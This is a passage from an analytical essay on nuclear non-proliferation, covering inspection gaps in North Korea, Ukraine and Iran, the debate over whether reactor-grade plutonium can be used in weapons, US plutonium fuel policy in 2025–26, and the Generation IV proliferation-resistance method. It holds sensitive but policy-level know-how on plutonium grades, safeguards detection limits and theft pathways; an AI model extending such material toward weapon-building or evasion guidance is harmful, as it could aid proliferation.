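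This is a strong argument against the claim that a reactor cannot contribute to a weapons programme, but a weaker one against the claim that a design can delay such a programme. The American review had also called the decision to acquire weapons basically political, and concluded that civil plants should at least not make that decision easy. Acton also accepts that technology matters, and in *Nuclear Power, Disarmament and Technological Restraint* (2009) calls for a debate on whether some technologies are too sensitive to deploy even if they would make economic sense. The two positions are consistent, because a technology can make a weapons programme much easier even if no technology can rule one out.

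The United States tried again in mid-2024, when NNSA began a project to build intrinsic barriers into advanced reactors and their fuel cycles. Arno and colleagues describe its first trials, which cover a small pressurised water reactor, a liquid-fuelled molten salt reactor, a pebble-bed reactor and a sodium-cooled reactor, with a large light water reactor for comparison. Each trial assumes that the host country has no other nuclear fuel-cycle facilities. Intrinsic barriers work best in that situation, because the state would have to build a reprocessing or enrichment plant from scratch. The team plans to add less favourable cases later, which should be more relevant to countries such as Japan.

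### When inspectors lose access

Extrinsic measures have a different weakness, because they need the host state's consent and physical access to the site. In 1946 the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, an American plan for international control of atomic energy, judged that inspecting nationally owned plants would not be enough. In the 1950s the American Atoms for Peace programme spread civil nuclear technology, and Miller (2001) writes that in the euphoria over it, most people reassured themselves that inspections could keep the risk low after all. The later NPT lets a state withdraw on three months' notice.

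North Korea shows what can happen next. From 1994 the IAEA kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods under seal at Yongbyon, where North Korea also had a reprocessing plant. In December 2002 the government broke the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, and the following month it announced it was leaving the NPT. By October 2003 it said it had reprocessed all the rods, and in 2006 it tested a nuclear device. The safeguards raised the alarm, and the breach was known worldwide within days. The fuel's radiation then delayed reprocessing by some months at most, much as the American review had predicted for a state with its own reprocessing plant, and other governments did not manage to use that time.

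Inspectors can also lose access without any decision by the host state. In March 2022, after Russian troops occupied the Chernobyl and Zaporizhzhia sites in Ukraine, the IAEA stopped receiving data from its monitoring equipment at both. It later restored the connections. Intrinsic barriers are useful in a case like this. Most of the material was spent fuel or low enriched uranium, which even a well-prepared state would need months to turn into weapon parts, so a short gap in the data was tolerable.

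The gap in Iran has been much longer. A year after the attacks of June 2025, inspectors had still not verified the country's high enriched uranium, some of it enriched to 60%. Arms Control Today's *Beyond Access* (2026) says the real test of the safeguards system comes when inspectors can't reach a site or their equipment stops sending data. Iran's material had almost no intrinsic protection, because it was not highly radioactive and most of the enrichment was already complete. For planning, the IAEA assumes such material could be converted for use in a weapon within weeks, although the damage to Iran's plants may have made the actual time much longer.

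Less sensitive material would have helped, but only for a limited time. The longest conversion time in the IAEA's table is 12 months, for low enriched uranium and thorium, and by mid-2026 inspectors had been without access to Iran's stock for about that long. Intrinsic barriers can compensate for weeks or months without inspections, but after a year inspectors would need to find and measure the material again, whatever its form.

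## Whether reactor-grade plutonium can be used in weapons

The mix of isotopes in spent fuel's plutonium may be another intrinsic barrier, and chemical processing cannot change it. Plutonium from power reactors contains far more of the heavier isotopes than the plutonium in existing weapons, and experts have argued since the 1970s about how much this hinders its use in weapons. If the barrier is strong, the IAEA could inspect most civil plutonium less often, and reprocessing would be less of a worry. Otherwise, plutonium separated from power station fuel needs much the same guards and inspections as plutonium from a weapons programme.

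### What time in a reactor does to plutonium

While fuel is in a reactor, some of the plutonium-239 that forms in it splits, and some captures neutrons and becomes plutonium-240, then plutonium-241 and plutonium-242. Another chain of captures, starting from uranium-235, produces plutonium-238. The share of isotopes other than plutonium-239 grows with *burn-up*, the amount of energy that each tonne of fuel has produced.

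In light water reactor fuel with a burn-up of 20 gigawatt-days per tonne, about 70% of the plutonium is plutonium-239 and 18% is plutonium-240, according to *Proliferation aspects of plutonium recycling* (Pellaud, 2002). At 60 gigawatt-days per tonne, the shares are 44% and 27%.

The US Department of Energy grades plutonium by its share of plutonium-240. These are its boundaries, as the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Plutonium Isotopics* sets them out:

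| Grade | Plutonium-240 | Typical source |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade | 7% or less ("super-grade" if 3% or less) | Military production reactors; the uranium blanket around the core of a fast breeder reactor |
| Fuel-grade | More than 7%, less than 19% | Reactors that make tritium; power reactor fuel removed early |
| Reactor-grade | 19% or more ("MOX-grade" from about 30%) | Power reactors in normal operation |

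Mixed oxide (MOX) fuel contains recycled plutonium as well as uranium. MOX-grade plutonium is the plutonium left in this fuel after it has been used in a reactor.

A power reactor can make weapons-grade plutonium if its fuel is unloaded early. In the early 1970s, leaking fuel rods forced the operator of the American Dresden-2 reactor to unload its entire first core early. The core held a few hundred kilograms of plutonium, some of it weapons-grade. A government that wanted such plutonium for weapons could unload fuel early on purpose.

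### Stray neutrons, heat and radiation

Isotopes other than plutonium-239 make a weapon harder to build in three ways, according to the Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997). Most importantly, plutonium-240 often splits spontaneously, releasing neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early, so that the weapon blows itself apart before releasing its full energy. Plutonium-238 decays quickly, which produces a lot of heat. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, whose gamma rays expose anyone handling the material to more radiation.

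J. Carson Mark, who had led weapons theory at Los Alamos early in the Cold War, wrote the best-known analysis of these problems. DeVolpi writes in *Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that the Nuclear Control Institute published it in 1990 and that a revised version appeared in a journal in 1993 at the Department of Energy's request. Mark concluded that the difficulties of the simplest kind of design were "not appreciably greater" with reactor-grade plutonium than with weapons-grade.

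In 1994, a US National Academy of Sciences committee studying what to do with plutonium from dismantled weapons also treated reactor-grade plutonium as usable in weapons. It recommended making the weapons plutonium about as hard to obtain as the plutonium in commercial spent fuel, a goal known as the *spent fuel standard*. The standard relies mostly on the bulk and radiation of spent fuel, because the committee did not expect the isotopic mix of reactor-grade plutonium to prevent anyone from making a weapon.

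In 1997 the Department of Energy said that a state or group with only first-generation weapons technology could use reactor-grade plutonium to make a device with a reliable yield of one or a few kilotons. Even if the chain reaction started at the worst moment, the radius of destruction would be about a third of that at Hiroshima. Advanced weapon states could make weapons broadly comparable to those made with weapons-grade plutonium. The department did not consider the plutonium's heat a significant hurdle, and regarded only nearly pure plutonium-238 as realistically unusable. Outsiders can't check some of the work behind this assessment because it is classified.

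### The objections of Pellaud, Kessler and parts of the industry

Bruno Pellaud headed the IAEA's safeguards department from 1993 to 1999 and later became president of the Swiss nuclear industry's association. He calls reactor-grade plutonium only "conceivably usable", and MOX-grade plutonium "practically unusable". He mainly objects that Mark explained the physics but dismissed the engineering. Mark's example also assumed fuel with a lower burn-up than many reactors now reach, and the heat problem gets worse as burn-up rises.

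Günther Kessler, a German reactor physicist, and his colleagues also focused on heat, arguing that plutonium with enough plutonium-238 would be too hot for a simple device. *Proving a Negative*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, argues that modern spent fuel cannot be used to make a weapon at all.

Pellaud also quotes Robert Dautray, a leading figure in the French weapons programme, who knew of no unclassified work that rigorously supported the usual warnings about separated plutonium. This is a fair complaint about the public evidence, but secrecy also makes it hard for those who doubt the warnings to prove their case. Both sides have also had policy interests. The American government was discouraging reprocessing in 1997, while Pellaud was defending it.

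Pellaud and the Department of Energy disagree less than their language suggests, because Pellaud says in a postscript that he does not question that the various grades could in theory be exploded. For ordinary reactor-grade plutonium, they mostly disagree about how hard it would be and who could do it.

### The 1962 test

The public argument often relies on a single American test. In 1962 the United States successfully exploded a device underground in Nevada, using what it called reactor-grade plutonium in place of weapons-grade. It declassified this fact in July 1977 and released a few more details in 1994. According to the Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, the yield was less than 20 kilotons and the plutonium came from the United Kingdom under a 1958 defence agreement. The department has withheld the exact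 yield, the quantity of plutonium and its isotopic composition because it thinks these details could help someone build a weapon.

The definition of "reactor-grade" has changed since the test. In 1962 American officials used only two grades, and any plutonium with more than 7% plutonium-240 was reactor-grade. They added a fuel-grade category in the early 1970s, which raised the lower limit for reactor-grade to 19%. Plutonium labelled reactor-grade in 1962 would therefore be fuel-grade today if it contained, for example, 10% plutonium-240.

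Pellaud thinks the test used fuel-grade plutonium, presumably with about 12% plutonium-240, but his source for the figure is a private communication. A better argument is that no records show the British plants at Calder Hall and Chapelcross making plutonium above today's threshold for reactor-grade before 1962. Both plants used gas-cooled reactors. The Australian office's figures give 18.1% plutonium-240 for the plutonium in typical spent fuel from such reactors, just below the threshold, so the British would probably have had to leave fuel in for longer than usual to reach it. DeVolpi, an American physicist, suggested that the material might have been even better than fuel-grade. Other analysts maintain that it was reactor-grade by the modern definition too. Jones observes in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...?* (2013) that the test has caused some of the most controversy,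 although it ought to have settled the question.

On the public evidence, the plutonium in the 1962 test seems more likely to have been fuel-grade, but only its isotopic composition could confirm this. If the share of plutonium-240 was about 12%, the test showed that plutonium well outside the weapons-grade range can explode, but it was much weaker evidence about modern spent fuel. The Department of Energy based its conclusion on this result, data from its other tests and its ability to predict how weapons behave, so proving that the plutonium was fuel-grade would weaken its case without refuting it.

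Critics are also suspicious of the timing of the disclosure. Atomic Insights claims that President Carter declassified the test to justify ending American recycling. But Carter gave up reprocessing in April 1977, three months before the declassification, so the disclosure could have helped him defend the decision later but was not part of his public case when he made it. The dispute is also older than the disclosure. In a speech printed in February 1977, which appears in CCNR's *Findings on Plutonium*, the American nuclear regulator Victor Gilinsky was already attacking the "old notion" that reactor-grade plutonium was unsuitable for weapons.

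### Possible, attractive, or within a terrorist group's reach

Whether reactor-grade plutonium is "usable" in weapons involves three separate questions: whether it can explode, whether a state would choose it, and whether a terrorist group could build a weapon with it.

There is good evidence that reactor-grade plutonium can explode. The American government says it can, based on classified data, and the best-informed critics accept this in principle. It is more doubtful that MOX-grade plutonium can be made to explode, at least by a builder with limited skills.

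A state may still prefer weapons-grade plutonium. Every state that had built plutonium weapons by 1997 had made weapons-grade plutonium for them. The United States once stretched its supply by mixing fuel-grade plutonium with super-grade. In the 1980s it considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to turn reactor-grade plutonium into weapons-grade, which suggests that the two were not equally convenient. The Department of Energy has said that weapons made from reactor-grade plutonium would need costly remote manufacturing and could expose military staff to more radiation.

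A state that wants weapons can usually get better material by unloading reactor fuel early or enriching uranium. Pellaud points out that South Africa and Iraq chose enrichment. However, a state that already had tonnes of separated reactor-grade plutonium might settle for a less convenient weapon if it were in a hurry, perhaps during a breakout. Sweden and Pakistan reportedly considered using reactor-grade plutonium. Inspectors therefore can't safely ignore it, even though it is a poor first choice.

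The disagreement about terrorists is sharper. The Department of Energy says that groups as well as states could make a crude weapon from reactor-grade plutonium. Pellaud replies that the work with conventional explosives would require extensive testing, which a group couldn't do without help from the country where it was based. He seems right that the engineering would be a serious obstacle for a small group. But it would be an obstacle with weapons-grade plutonium too, and a group with a choice of materials would probably prefer highly enriched uranium, which works in simpler weapons. A security manager therefore has little reason to guard separated plutonium less strictly because it is reactor-grade.

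### Why the IAEA treats nearly all plutonium alike

The IAEA applies the same safeguards, including the 8 kg significant quantity, to all mixtures of plutonium isotopes, whichever a state might prefer, because almost any of them might explode. The one exemption is for plutonium containing 80% or more plutonium-238, which gives off so much heat that a weapon would not be stable. The exemption has to be requested, and under the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 75.26 Exemption from IAEA safeguards*, the US government may request it from the IAEA.

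No ordinary power reactor produces plutonium close to this threshold. Even at the highest burn-up in Pellaud's figures, only 3.5% of the plutonium is plutonium-238. In practice, the exemption is for specialised material, such as the heat sources that power some spacecraft.

A single rule also means that the best weapons material gets no extra attention. In 1997 the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office reported that spent light water reactor fuel under safeguards contained at least 800 kg (100 significant quantities) of plutonium that was weapons-grade or near the lower end of fuel-grade. Another 4.2 tonnes was in the upper part of the fuel-grade range. Together these amounts made up only about 3% of the plutonium in such fuel.

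The Australian office proposed identifying these assemblies and grouping them in the spent fuel pond, which a designer could plan for. Inspectors would aim to detect a loss within one month instead of three, with a higher probability, for example 50% instead of 20%. This would cost little because so few assemblies are involved, and it would make sense whoever is right about reactor-grade plutonium.

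Pellaud wanted to tighten these controls too, but relax the rest. For separated plutonium with 17 to 30% plutonium-240, he would double the significant quantity to 16 kg and allow three months to detect a loss. Above 30%, he would drop the significant quantity and check only occasionally.

The relaxation would have a large effect at a plant like Rokkasho. With a 1% measurement error, a material balance every three months could reliably detect only losses of about 60 kg or more, which is nearly four significant quantities even at Pellaud's higher figure. Pellaud's proposal therefore relies on the disputed claim that reactor-grade plutonium is so hard to use in weapons that a loss of this size could go unnoticed for some time without much danger.

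The IAEA has since relaxed some inspections without treating the grades of plutonium differently. DFAT's *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, also from the Australian government, explains that the time goal for spent fuel can rise from three months to a year once the agency has credible assurance that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. This saves inspectors much of the work that Pellaud wanted to save, without anyone having to judge the plutonium's quality. The Australians still thought new plutonium categories might be useful, but worried that they would make the system too rigid.

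### Making the isotopes worse on purpose

Some engineers would rather make the plutonium less suitable for weapons than change the inspections. One method is to recycle it as MOX fuel. In the figures Pellaud uses, this raises the plutonium-240 share from 24% to 32% and lowers the plutonium-239 share from 60% to 40%, which he considers a strong argument for recycling. But the operator first has to separate the plutonium from the fission products that protect it, and Pellaud calls the stocks of separated plutonium waiting for reactors the Achilles' heel of reprocessing. Leaving the fuel in the reactor for longer also makes the mix of isotopes worse for weapons, and it requires no separation.

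Kessler's approach was to change what goes into the fuel so that the plutonium would contain enough plutonium-238 to be too hot to use easily in a weapon. How much would be enough is part of the dispute, and the IAEA would still apply full safeguards to plutonium containing less than 80% plutonium-238. The heat also fades, because plutonium-238 has a half-life of about 88 years. After 300 years, only about a tenth of it would remain, along with nearly all the plutonium-239.

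Blending is a more modest idea. The blanket of a fast breeder reactor can contain plutonium with only about 4% plutonium-240. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office wanted operators to reprocess such material only together with ordinary spent fuel, so that weapons-grade plutonium never left a plant as a separate product. Japan had accepted this in principle for its experimental work. One kilogram of blanket plutonium would need about three kilograms of typical reactor plutonium, with 24% plutonium-240, to raise the mixture to 19%. The isotopes could not be separated chemically afterwards. But, as with spiking, the state could stop blending, so inspectors would have to monitor the fuel entering the plant.

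### American plutonium fuel in 2025 and 2026

For decades the United States told other countries that all plutonium was a weapons risk and discouraged its civil use. In May 2025 President Trump changed course, ordering the Energy Department to stop most of its programme for diluting and burying surplus weapons plutonium and to offer the material to industry as fuel. His executive order also called for policies to support recycling spent fuel.

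In October 2025 the Department of Energy invited companies to apply for up to 19 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium, according to *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman* (Wilkins, 2025). One likely recipient was Oklo, a reactor start-up formerly chaired by Altman, the head of OpenAI. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists doubted that the government would impose adequate standards. By June 2026 the department was in advanced negotiations with industry and described the plutonium as a possible "national energy asset" (Department of Energy, 2026). *Nuclear Startups Are in “Advanced Negotiations” to Buy Cold War Plutonium* (nuclear-news, 2026) gives a much larger figure of more than 50 tons, and quotes the New York Times as saying that private companies had never before been offered American weapons-grade plutonium.

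In September 2026 environmental groups demanded a public review of the plan, as nuclear-news' *Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway* (2026) reports. In their letter, they put the amount of plutonium at 19.7 tonnes, or nearly 2,500 significant quantities.

The dispute about reactor-grade plutonium has almost no bearing on this material, because everyone agrees that weapons-grade plutonium can be used in weapons. Pellaud expected any country that released such plutonium for civil fuel to demand controls much stricter than the usual international ones. Using it in a reactor would make its isotopic mix less attractive for weapons, but it would first have to leave government stores, be transported and pass through fuel plants. Because the United States is a nuclear-weapon state, the immediate concern is theft rather than diversion by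 the government.

Recycling commercial spent fuel makes the old dispute relevant again, because it could produce separated reactor-grade plutonium, or a less pure product if companies use pyroprocessing. The Energy Department does not appear to have withdrawn its 1997 assessment. American diplomats can still cite it when they ask another country not to reprocess, but that country can now point out that the US government is promoting plutonium fuel at home.

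## The Generation IV method for evaluating proliferation resistance and physical protection

The isotopes in plutonium are only one thing that might slow a weapons programme. A designer must also consider walls, cameras, inspectors and the time it takes to process fuel, and improving one of these can make another worse. The best-known method for weighing them comes from the Generation IV International Forum, through which governments cooperate on research into six families of advanced reactors. In 2002 the forum set four goals for these reactors: sustainability, economics, safety and reliability, and a combined goal of proliferation resistance and physical protection. To meet the last goal, a reactor should be "a very unattractive and the least desirable route" to weapons material, and should be better protected against terrorism.

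The Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) explains that in 2002 experts could judge designs against this goal only roughly, because they had no accepted measures. That December the forum set up a working group to develop some. The group published its method in 2006 and updated it in 2011 as Revision 6, which it was still using more than a decade later.

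### From threats to pathways

The working group borrowed the structure of safety analysis. A safety analyst starts with an event such as a burst pipe, works out how the plant would respond, and estimates the consequences. In the Generation IV method, the event is a deliberate act by the host state, or by thieves or saboteurs.

Analysts begin by defining the threat. For proliferation resistance, the actor is a non-nuclear-weapon state that controls the plant and is subject to IAEA safeguards. Analysts specify its skills, money, uranium supplies and existing nuclear plants, and the kind of weapon it wants, because a state in a hurry for one crude device would behave differently from a state planning a reliable arsenal. It might divert material or misuse the plant, secretly or openly, or copy the plant's equipment at a secret site. For physical protection, the actors are outsiders, insiders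 or both working together, and analysts specify their numbers, weapons and aims. (Regulators' official threat definitions serve a similar purpose.)

The analysts then divide the site into elements, such as a reactor or a fuel store, and look for targets in each. A target can be nuclear material, equipment that the state could misuse or copy, or a set of safety equipment that a saboteur could wreck. The working group wants the list of targets to include every waste stream, however little plutonium it normally contains, because an operator could secretly add more.

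For each target, the analysts trace *pathways*, the sequences of actions the actor could take to achieve its goal. A state has to acquire the material, process it into metal and make the weapon, and it could do some of this at the declared plant and the rest elsewhere. Analysts usually leave out the details of making the weapon. A large site can have too many pathways to study individually, so they group similar ones and analyse a few representative ones. They estimate a set of measures for each step, combine them for the whole pathway, and compare the pathways to find the weakest points.

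All the results assume that somebody makes the attempt. Analysts don't estimate how likely that is, so the same reactor would get the same ratings in two countries with equal skills and budgets, even if one had no interest in weapons and the other had a secret programme. A high detection probability means that a state that tried would probably be caught, but an exporter would need a separate political judgement of how risky the reactor would be in a particular country.

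### Six measures for the host state

Revision 6 gives example scales for the six measures of proliferation resistance, although analysts may choose others. A higher rating means more resistance.

| Measure | How analysts can estimate it | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | Chance that the state fails for technical reasons | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–95% | 95–100% |
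| Cost | Yearly cost as a share of the military budget | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–100% | over 100% |
| Time | From the first action to the end of processing | under 3 months | 3 months–1 year | 1–10 years | 10–30 years | over 30 years |
| Material type | Which material a state would prefer | high enriched uranium | weapons-grade plutonium | reactor-grade plutonium | "deep-burn" plutonium | low enriched uranium |
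| Detection probability | Chance that safeguards detect the attempt | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–95% | 95–100% |
| Detection resource efficiency | Gigawatt-years of electricity per inspector-day | under 0.01 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.04–0.1 | 0.1–0.3 | over 0.3 |

The first four measures depend mainly on the plant and the state, and the last two also depend on inspections. The cost rating depends on the state's military budget. Revision 6 suggests assuming about $2 billion a year for a country that has only reactors and $20 billion for one with a full fuel cycle. A weapons project costing $200 million a year would take 10% of the smaller budget but 1% of the larger one, so the rating would fall from "low" to "very low" without any change to the reactor.

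The scale for material type avoids much of the dispute about reactor-grade plutonium because it ranks materials by which ones a state would prefer, not by whether they could explode. "Deep-burn" plutonium, which has spent even longer in reactors, ranks as less attractive than ordinary reactor-grade plutonium, but the working group says it is still usable in a weapon. The group also acknowledges that specialists disagree about where the boundaries between categories should be.

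Detection probability builds up along a pathway. If the chances of detection at each step are independent, analysts multiply together the chances of escaping notice and subtract the result from one:

P(detected) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₙ)

If each of five steps carries a 10% chance of detection, the inspectors have a 41% chance overall, so five "low" ratings add up to a "medium". This calculation assumes that the chances are independent, which can overstate the total. If the same camera covers three of the steps and fails, the inspectors lose all three chances at once.

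Detection resource efficiency is probably the weakest of the six measures. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs all year and needs ten inspector-days would score 0.1 (one gigawatt-year divided by ten inspector-days). A pebble-bed reactor could score badly because inspectors have so many pebbles to account for, even though a state would need tens of thousands of them to make a weapon. The working group acknowledges that the measure can hide this resistance. It also points out that a reactor with its own recycling plant would score worse than one that sends its fuel to a plant outside the assessment.

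### Three measures for thieves and saboteurs

The method uses three measures of physical protection: the probability that the adversary succeeds, the consequences if they do, and the resources the operator spends on protection. Multiplying the first two gives the risk, and the designer's task is to reduce the resources needed to keep that risk acceptable.

The adversary's success depends largely on timing. If an alarm sounds while thieves still have 20 minutes of doors and walls ahead of them, guards who need five minutes should arrive in time. An alarm on the last door would be almost useless. For its own case study, the working group rated the adversary's chance of success as high if it was above 80% and low if it was between 10% and 50%. It rated protection costs as high if they exceeded 10% of the plant's operating costs. Losing a significant quantity of plutonium or high enriched uranium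 counted as a high consequence. For sabotage, Revision 6 suggests asking whether the radioactive release would stay inside the building, spread only within the site or reach the public.

A saboteur usually has to disable several components to cause a radioactive release. Anyone with simple tools can wreck some of them, such as circuit boards and pump motors, but destroying others, such as reinforced concrete walls, would take large explosive charges. The working group advises designers to include at least one resilient component in every set that a saboteur would have to disable.

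### Four sodium-cooled reactors on one site

In 2007 and 2008 the working group tried the method on a hypothetical site called the Example Sodium Fast Reactor. The Generation IV International Forum's *Overview of PR&PP Case Study for the Example Sodium Cooled Fast Reactor* (2011) describes the site as having four 350-megawatt reactors, fuel stores, and a plant that recycles the spent fuel by pyroprocessing, an electrochemical method. The plant also takes in spent fuel from light water reactors to top up its supply.

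The site would make about 136 fuel assemblies a year, containing about 3 tonnes of transuranic elements (those heavier than uranium, here mostly plutonium). That is about 340 significant quantities, or about 2.5 per assembly. The group's preliminary safeguards plan had ten material balance areas and 27 measurement points.

The group assumed a host state with developed industry that wanted at least one significant quantity of plutonium. One team chose five targets for diversion and traced ten pathways. Another looked at misuse and concentrated on a state that secretly irradiates uranium in the reactors and extracts the plutonium at a hidden plant. These are the ratings for three of the pathways:

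| | Metal ingots leave in a container for fuel assembly parts | Metal ingots leave in a container for recycled uranium | Secret irradiation of uranium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty | low | low | medium |
| Time | medium | medium | medium |
| Cost | very low | very low | very low |
| Material type | medium (reactor-grade) | medium (reactor-grade) | low (weapons-grade) |
| Detection probability | medium | high | low to high |
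| Detection resource efficiency | high | high | low to high |

The two diversion pathways can be ranked because they differ only in detection probability. A state would be less likely to be caught using the container for assembly parts, so the designer should address that exit first. Diversion and misuse can't be clearly ranked against each other, because misuse is technically harder but produces better weapons material, and its chance of detection is too uncertain to compare. The working group would keep both on what it calls the *efficient frontier*, the set of pathways that nobody can rank without deciding how much each measure matters.

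The ratings were less helpful for choosing a reactor core. The group repeated the misuse analysis for a core that would burn transuranic elements about three times as fast, and every overall rating stayed the same. The diversion team judged that changing the core would have only a minor effect, mainly on the mix of isotopes. Perhaps the choice of core matters little on a site with its own recycling plant, where a state could find separated material elsewhere. But the scales may also be too coarse to show useful improvements. For example, a design change that cut a state's chance of success from 70% to 30% would leave technical difficulty rated "medium", although a cut from 90% to 45% would change the rating.

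A third team studied breakout and concluded that it is more a change to other pathways than a separate pathway. A state could break out immediately, begin secretly and break out only if caught, or follow a secret schedule that ends in breakout. The team therefore estimated only how long each option would take for five targets, including the inner uranium blanket of a breeder version of the reactor and the stock of fresh fuel. A blanket therefore gives a state another target in a breakout, even if the overall ratings for diversion barely change.

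The last team imagined an assault by twelve attackers with military training and one insider. It found that most of the attractive material was in a few places, including the shielded room that held the metal ingots. Attackers could try to enter through an equipment port, a window, a ventilation opening or the wall itself. Guards can prevent theft by stopping the attackers from leaving with the material, but to prevent sabotage they have to keep them away from the equipment. Because the targets for theft and sabotage were close together, guards could not tell early enough which the attackers intended. The team therefore recommended strong detection at the perimeter and better use of barriers that the plant needed anyway, such as the thick walls around shielded rooms and the reactors' passive safety systems.

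Most of the other advice to designers was general. The working group wanted a combination of design features and safeguards to cover every plausible pathway, and it told analysts to write down their assumptions. If an analyst assumes that a door will delay intruders for ten minutes, that figure should become a design requirement for the door. This practice is useful, but the study gives no example of a redesigned door, exit or fuel route with before-and-after ratings.

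Boyer (2009), in *Implications for Advanced Safeguards Derived from PR&PP Case Study Results*, writes that inspectors would need radiation detectors and special viewing devices to follow fuel through the opaque sodium. A designer could decide early to keep fuel under sodium only in the reactor vessel and not in a storage pool as well, which Boyer says would make tracking much easier.

Boyer also found a serious accounting problem. A conventional reprocessing plant can measure its incoming plutonium in an accountability tank to within 0.3–1%. The example site would have no such tank, so inspectors would have to rely on the reactor operator's calculations, which are uncertain by 3–10%. The recycling plant would receive about 2.7 tonnes of transuranic elements each year in the site's own spent fuel. If the error ran in the same direction all year, it would amount to 80–270 kg, or 9–31 significant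 quantities.

Even the number of inspections was uncertain. If the IAEA counted the fresh fuel as irradiated because of the radioactive elements mixed into it, inspectors would check it four times a year. If the radiation proved too weak to be much of a barrier, they would check it monthly. Boyer warns that a wrong classification could let a diversion go unnoticed for too long.

### The six reactor families

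The working group has also written a white paper on each family with the committees that coordinate research on it. The first set appeared in 2011. *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Crosscutting Topics*, by Nguyen, Cipiti and colleagues, lists the updates: sodium-cooled and lead-cooled fast reactors in 2021, gas-cooled fast, supercritical water and very high temperature reactors in 2022, and molten salt reactors in December 2023.

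Cipiti, Cheng and colleagues summarise the findings in *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection White Papers*. The supercritical water reactor is closest to today's plants, since inspectors could see its fuel assemblies and use familiar methods. Molten salt reactors that process their fuel on site would have the strictest accounting requirements, although a state would need to handle a lot of highly radioactive salt to get a significant quantity of nuclear material. Very high temperature reactors hold their fuel in either pebbles or graphite blocks. Inspectors could count the blocks but couldn't use the Cherenkov glow to check them.

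The three fast reactors would use fuel with a high plutonium content. The sodium-cooled reactor's blanket would produce high-quality plutonium, and the suggested remedy is to mix other transuranic elements into the blanket and apply safeguards. The summaries for the gas-cooled and lead-cooled reactors read more like lists of advantages. For example, the lead-cooled reactor is credited with needing no enrichment, but its fuel cycle depends on recycling plutonium, which is just as sensitive as enrichment. The reactor committees helped write these assessments and have an interest in making their own technology look good.

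The white papers are qualitative and do not rank the six reactor families, so a government couldn't use them to choose a reactor, but they give designers a convenient list of problems to solve. One of the clearest recommendations, in the Generation IV International Forum's *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Crosscutting Topics* (2022), is that a single assembly should preferably contain much less than one significant quantity, so that a thief or a state would need many of them. The assemblies at the example sodium site would not meet this recommendation.

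Reactor companies requested the group's next study at a forum meeting in Toronto in 2022, asking how a reactor's location would affect its proliferation resistance and physical protection. Sandia National Laboratories' *Gen IV PRPP Siting Study and 3S Study Update* (2026) reports that the group finished the study in December 2025. The study concentrates on small reactors and covers remote places, sites near cities, floating and underwater power stations, and civilian ships.

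Many of the study's topics are trade-offs, such as sealing a core versus being able to inspect it. A site with one reactor involves less movement of equipment than a site with several. Companies could ship reactors with or without fuel, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend a cost-benefit analysis to find the best number of shipments. Reactors that run without staff would depend on unattended monitoring and secure data links. Nguyen and colleagues also note that fuel enriched to just under 20% is slightly more attractive for weapons than ordinary low enriched fuel. These points might help a company choose between sites. Industry requested the study, which suggests that some vendors value the group's advice.

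### Expert judgement and the missing score

Most ratings in the Generation IV method come from expert judgement. Revision 6 warns that experts often underestimate uncertainty, stick to their first impressions or follow their colleagues. The working group therefore recommends a formal procedure with four to six experts from different fields and countries. The experts first make their estimates separately and explain their reasons. A facilitator collects the answers in a draft report, the experts comment on it, and they meet to resolve or record their differences.

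This should catch careless mistakes and make the reasoning easier for others to follow, but it can't show whether the estimates are right. A safety analyst can check a pump's estimated failure rate against the records of many real pumps, but there are far too few known diversions from civil plants to check detection probabilities in the same way. Much of the information about weapons design and security is also secret, so outside reviewers may not be able to repeat an assessment.

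Policymakers also complain that the method gives no single score. The working group refuses to combine the measures because it would have to guess how much a state cares about each one. A state that feared sanctions might care most about avoiding detection, while a state already planning to break out might care mainly about speed. A single score would hide that difference, as well as the weak exit that a designer could fix. The group seems right, although readers choosing between two reactors will still add up the ratings in their heads, probably giving each the same weight.

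In 2013 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed methods of this kind in *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* and doubted that they were of much use to policymakers. The working group's later publications put more emphasis on designers, which is a reasonable response to such criticism. Designers need to know which exit to close or which measurement to improve, and they can use that information without knowing whether a particular government wants weapons.

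But there is little public evidence that the method has changed a design. The 2007–2008 study used an invented site. A team from several American laboratories later used the method to compare four types of reactor, but the results were still unpublished in 2011. The team did conclude that designers directly influence only three of the six measures: material type, detection probability and detection resource efficiency. In August 2025, *Evaluation Methodology in Support of PR&PP by Design for Fast Reactors* (van der Ende, 2025) still used the example sodium site to explain how the method supports design. Companies may have used the method privately, but after more than twenty years the working group should be able to name at least one real reactor whose design it changed.

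### The American laboratories' alternative

The US laboratories working on NNSA's project to build barriers into advanced reactors have taken a different approach. Arno and colleagues describe a draft method with twelve attributes, most of which engineers can calculate from a computer model of the reactor. Five concern the reactor and its fuel, such as how much fissile material it can produce and how many items a state would have to remove to get one significant quantity. Six concern the material after removal, including how long a state would need to turn it into metal and how much heat and radiation the metal would give off. The twelfth covers features that could help a state misuse the plant, such as refuelling during operation or spare room for irradiating uranium.

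The laboratories tried this on a design for a 250-megawatt (thermal) sodium-cooled test reactor. They replaced its fuel, which contained plutonium and other transuranic elements, with uranium enriched to 19.75%. A state would then have to remove five times as many items of fresh fuel to get a significant quantity. The *critical mass* of the fresh material, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, rose by a factor of 73. For plutonium in the spent fuel, the number of items needed quadrupled, but the critical mass stayed about the same.

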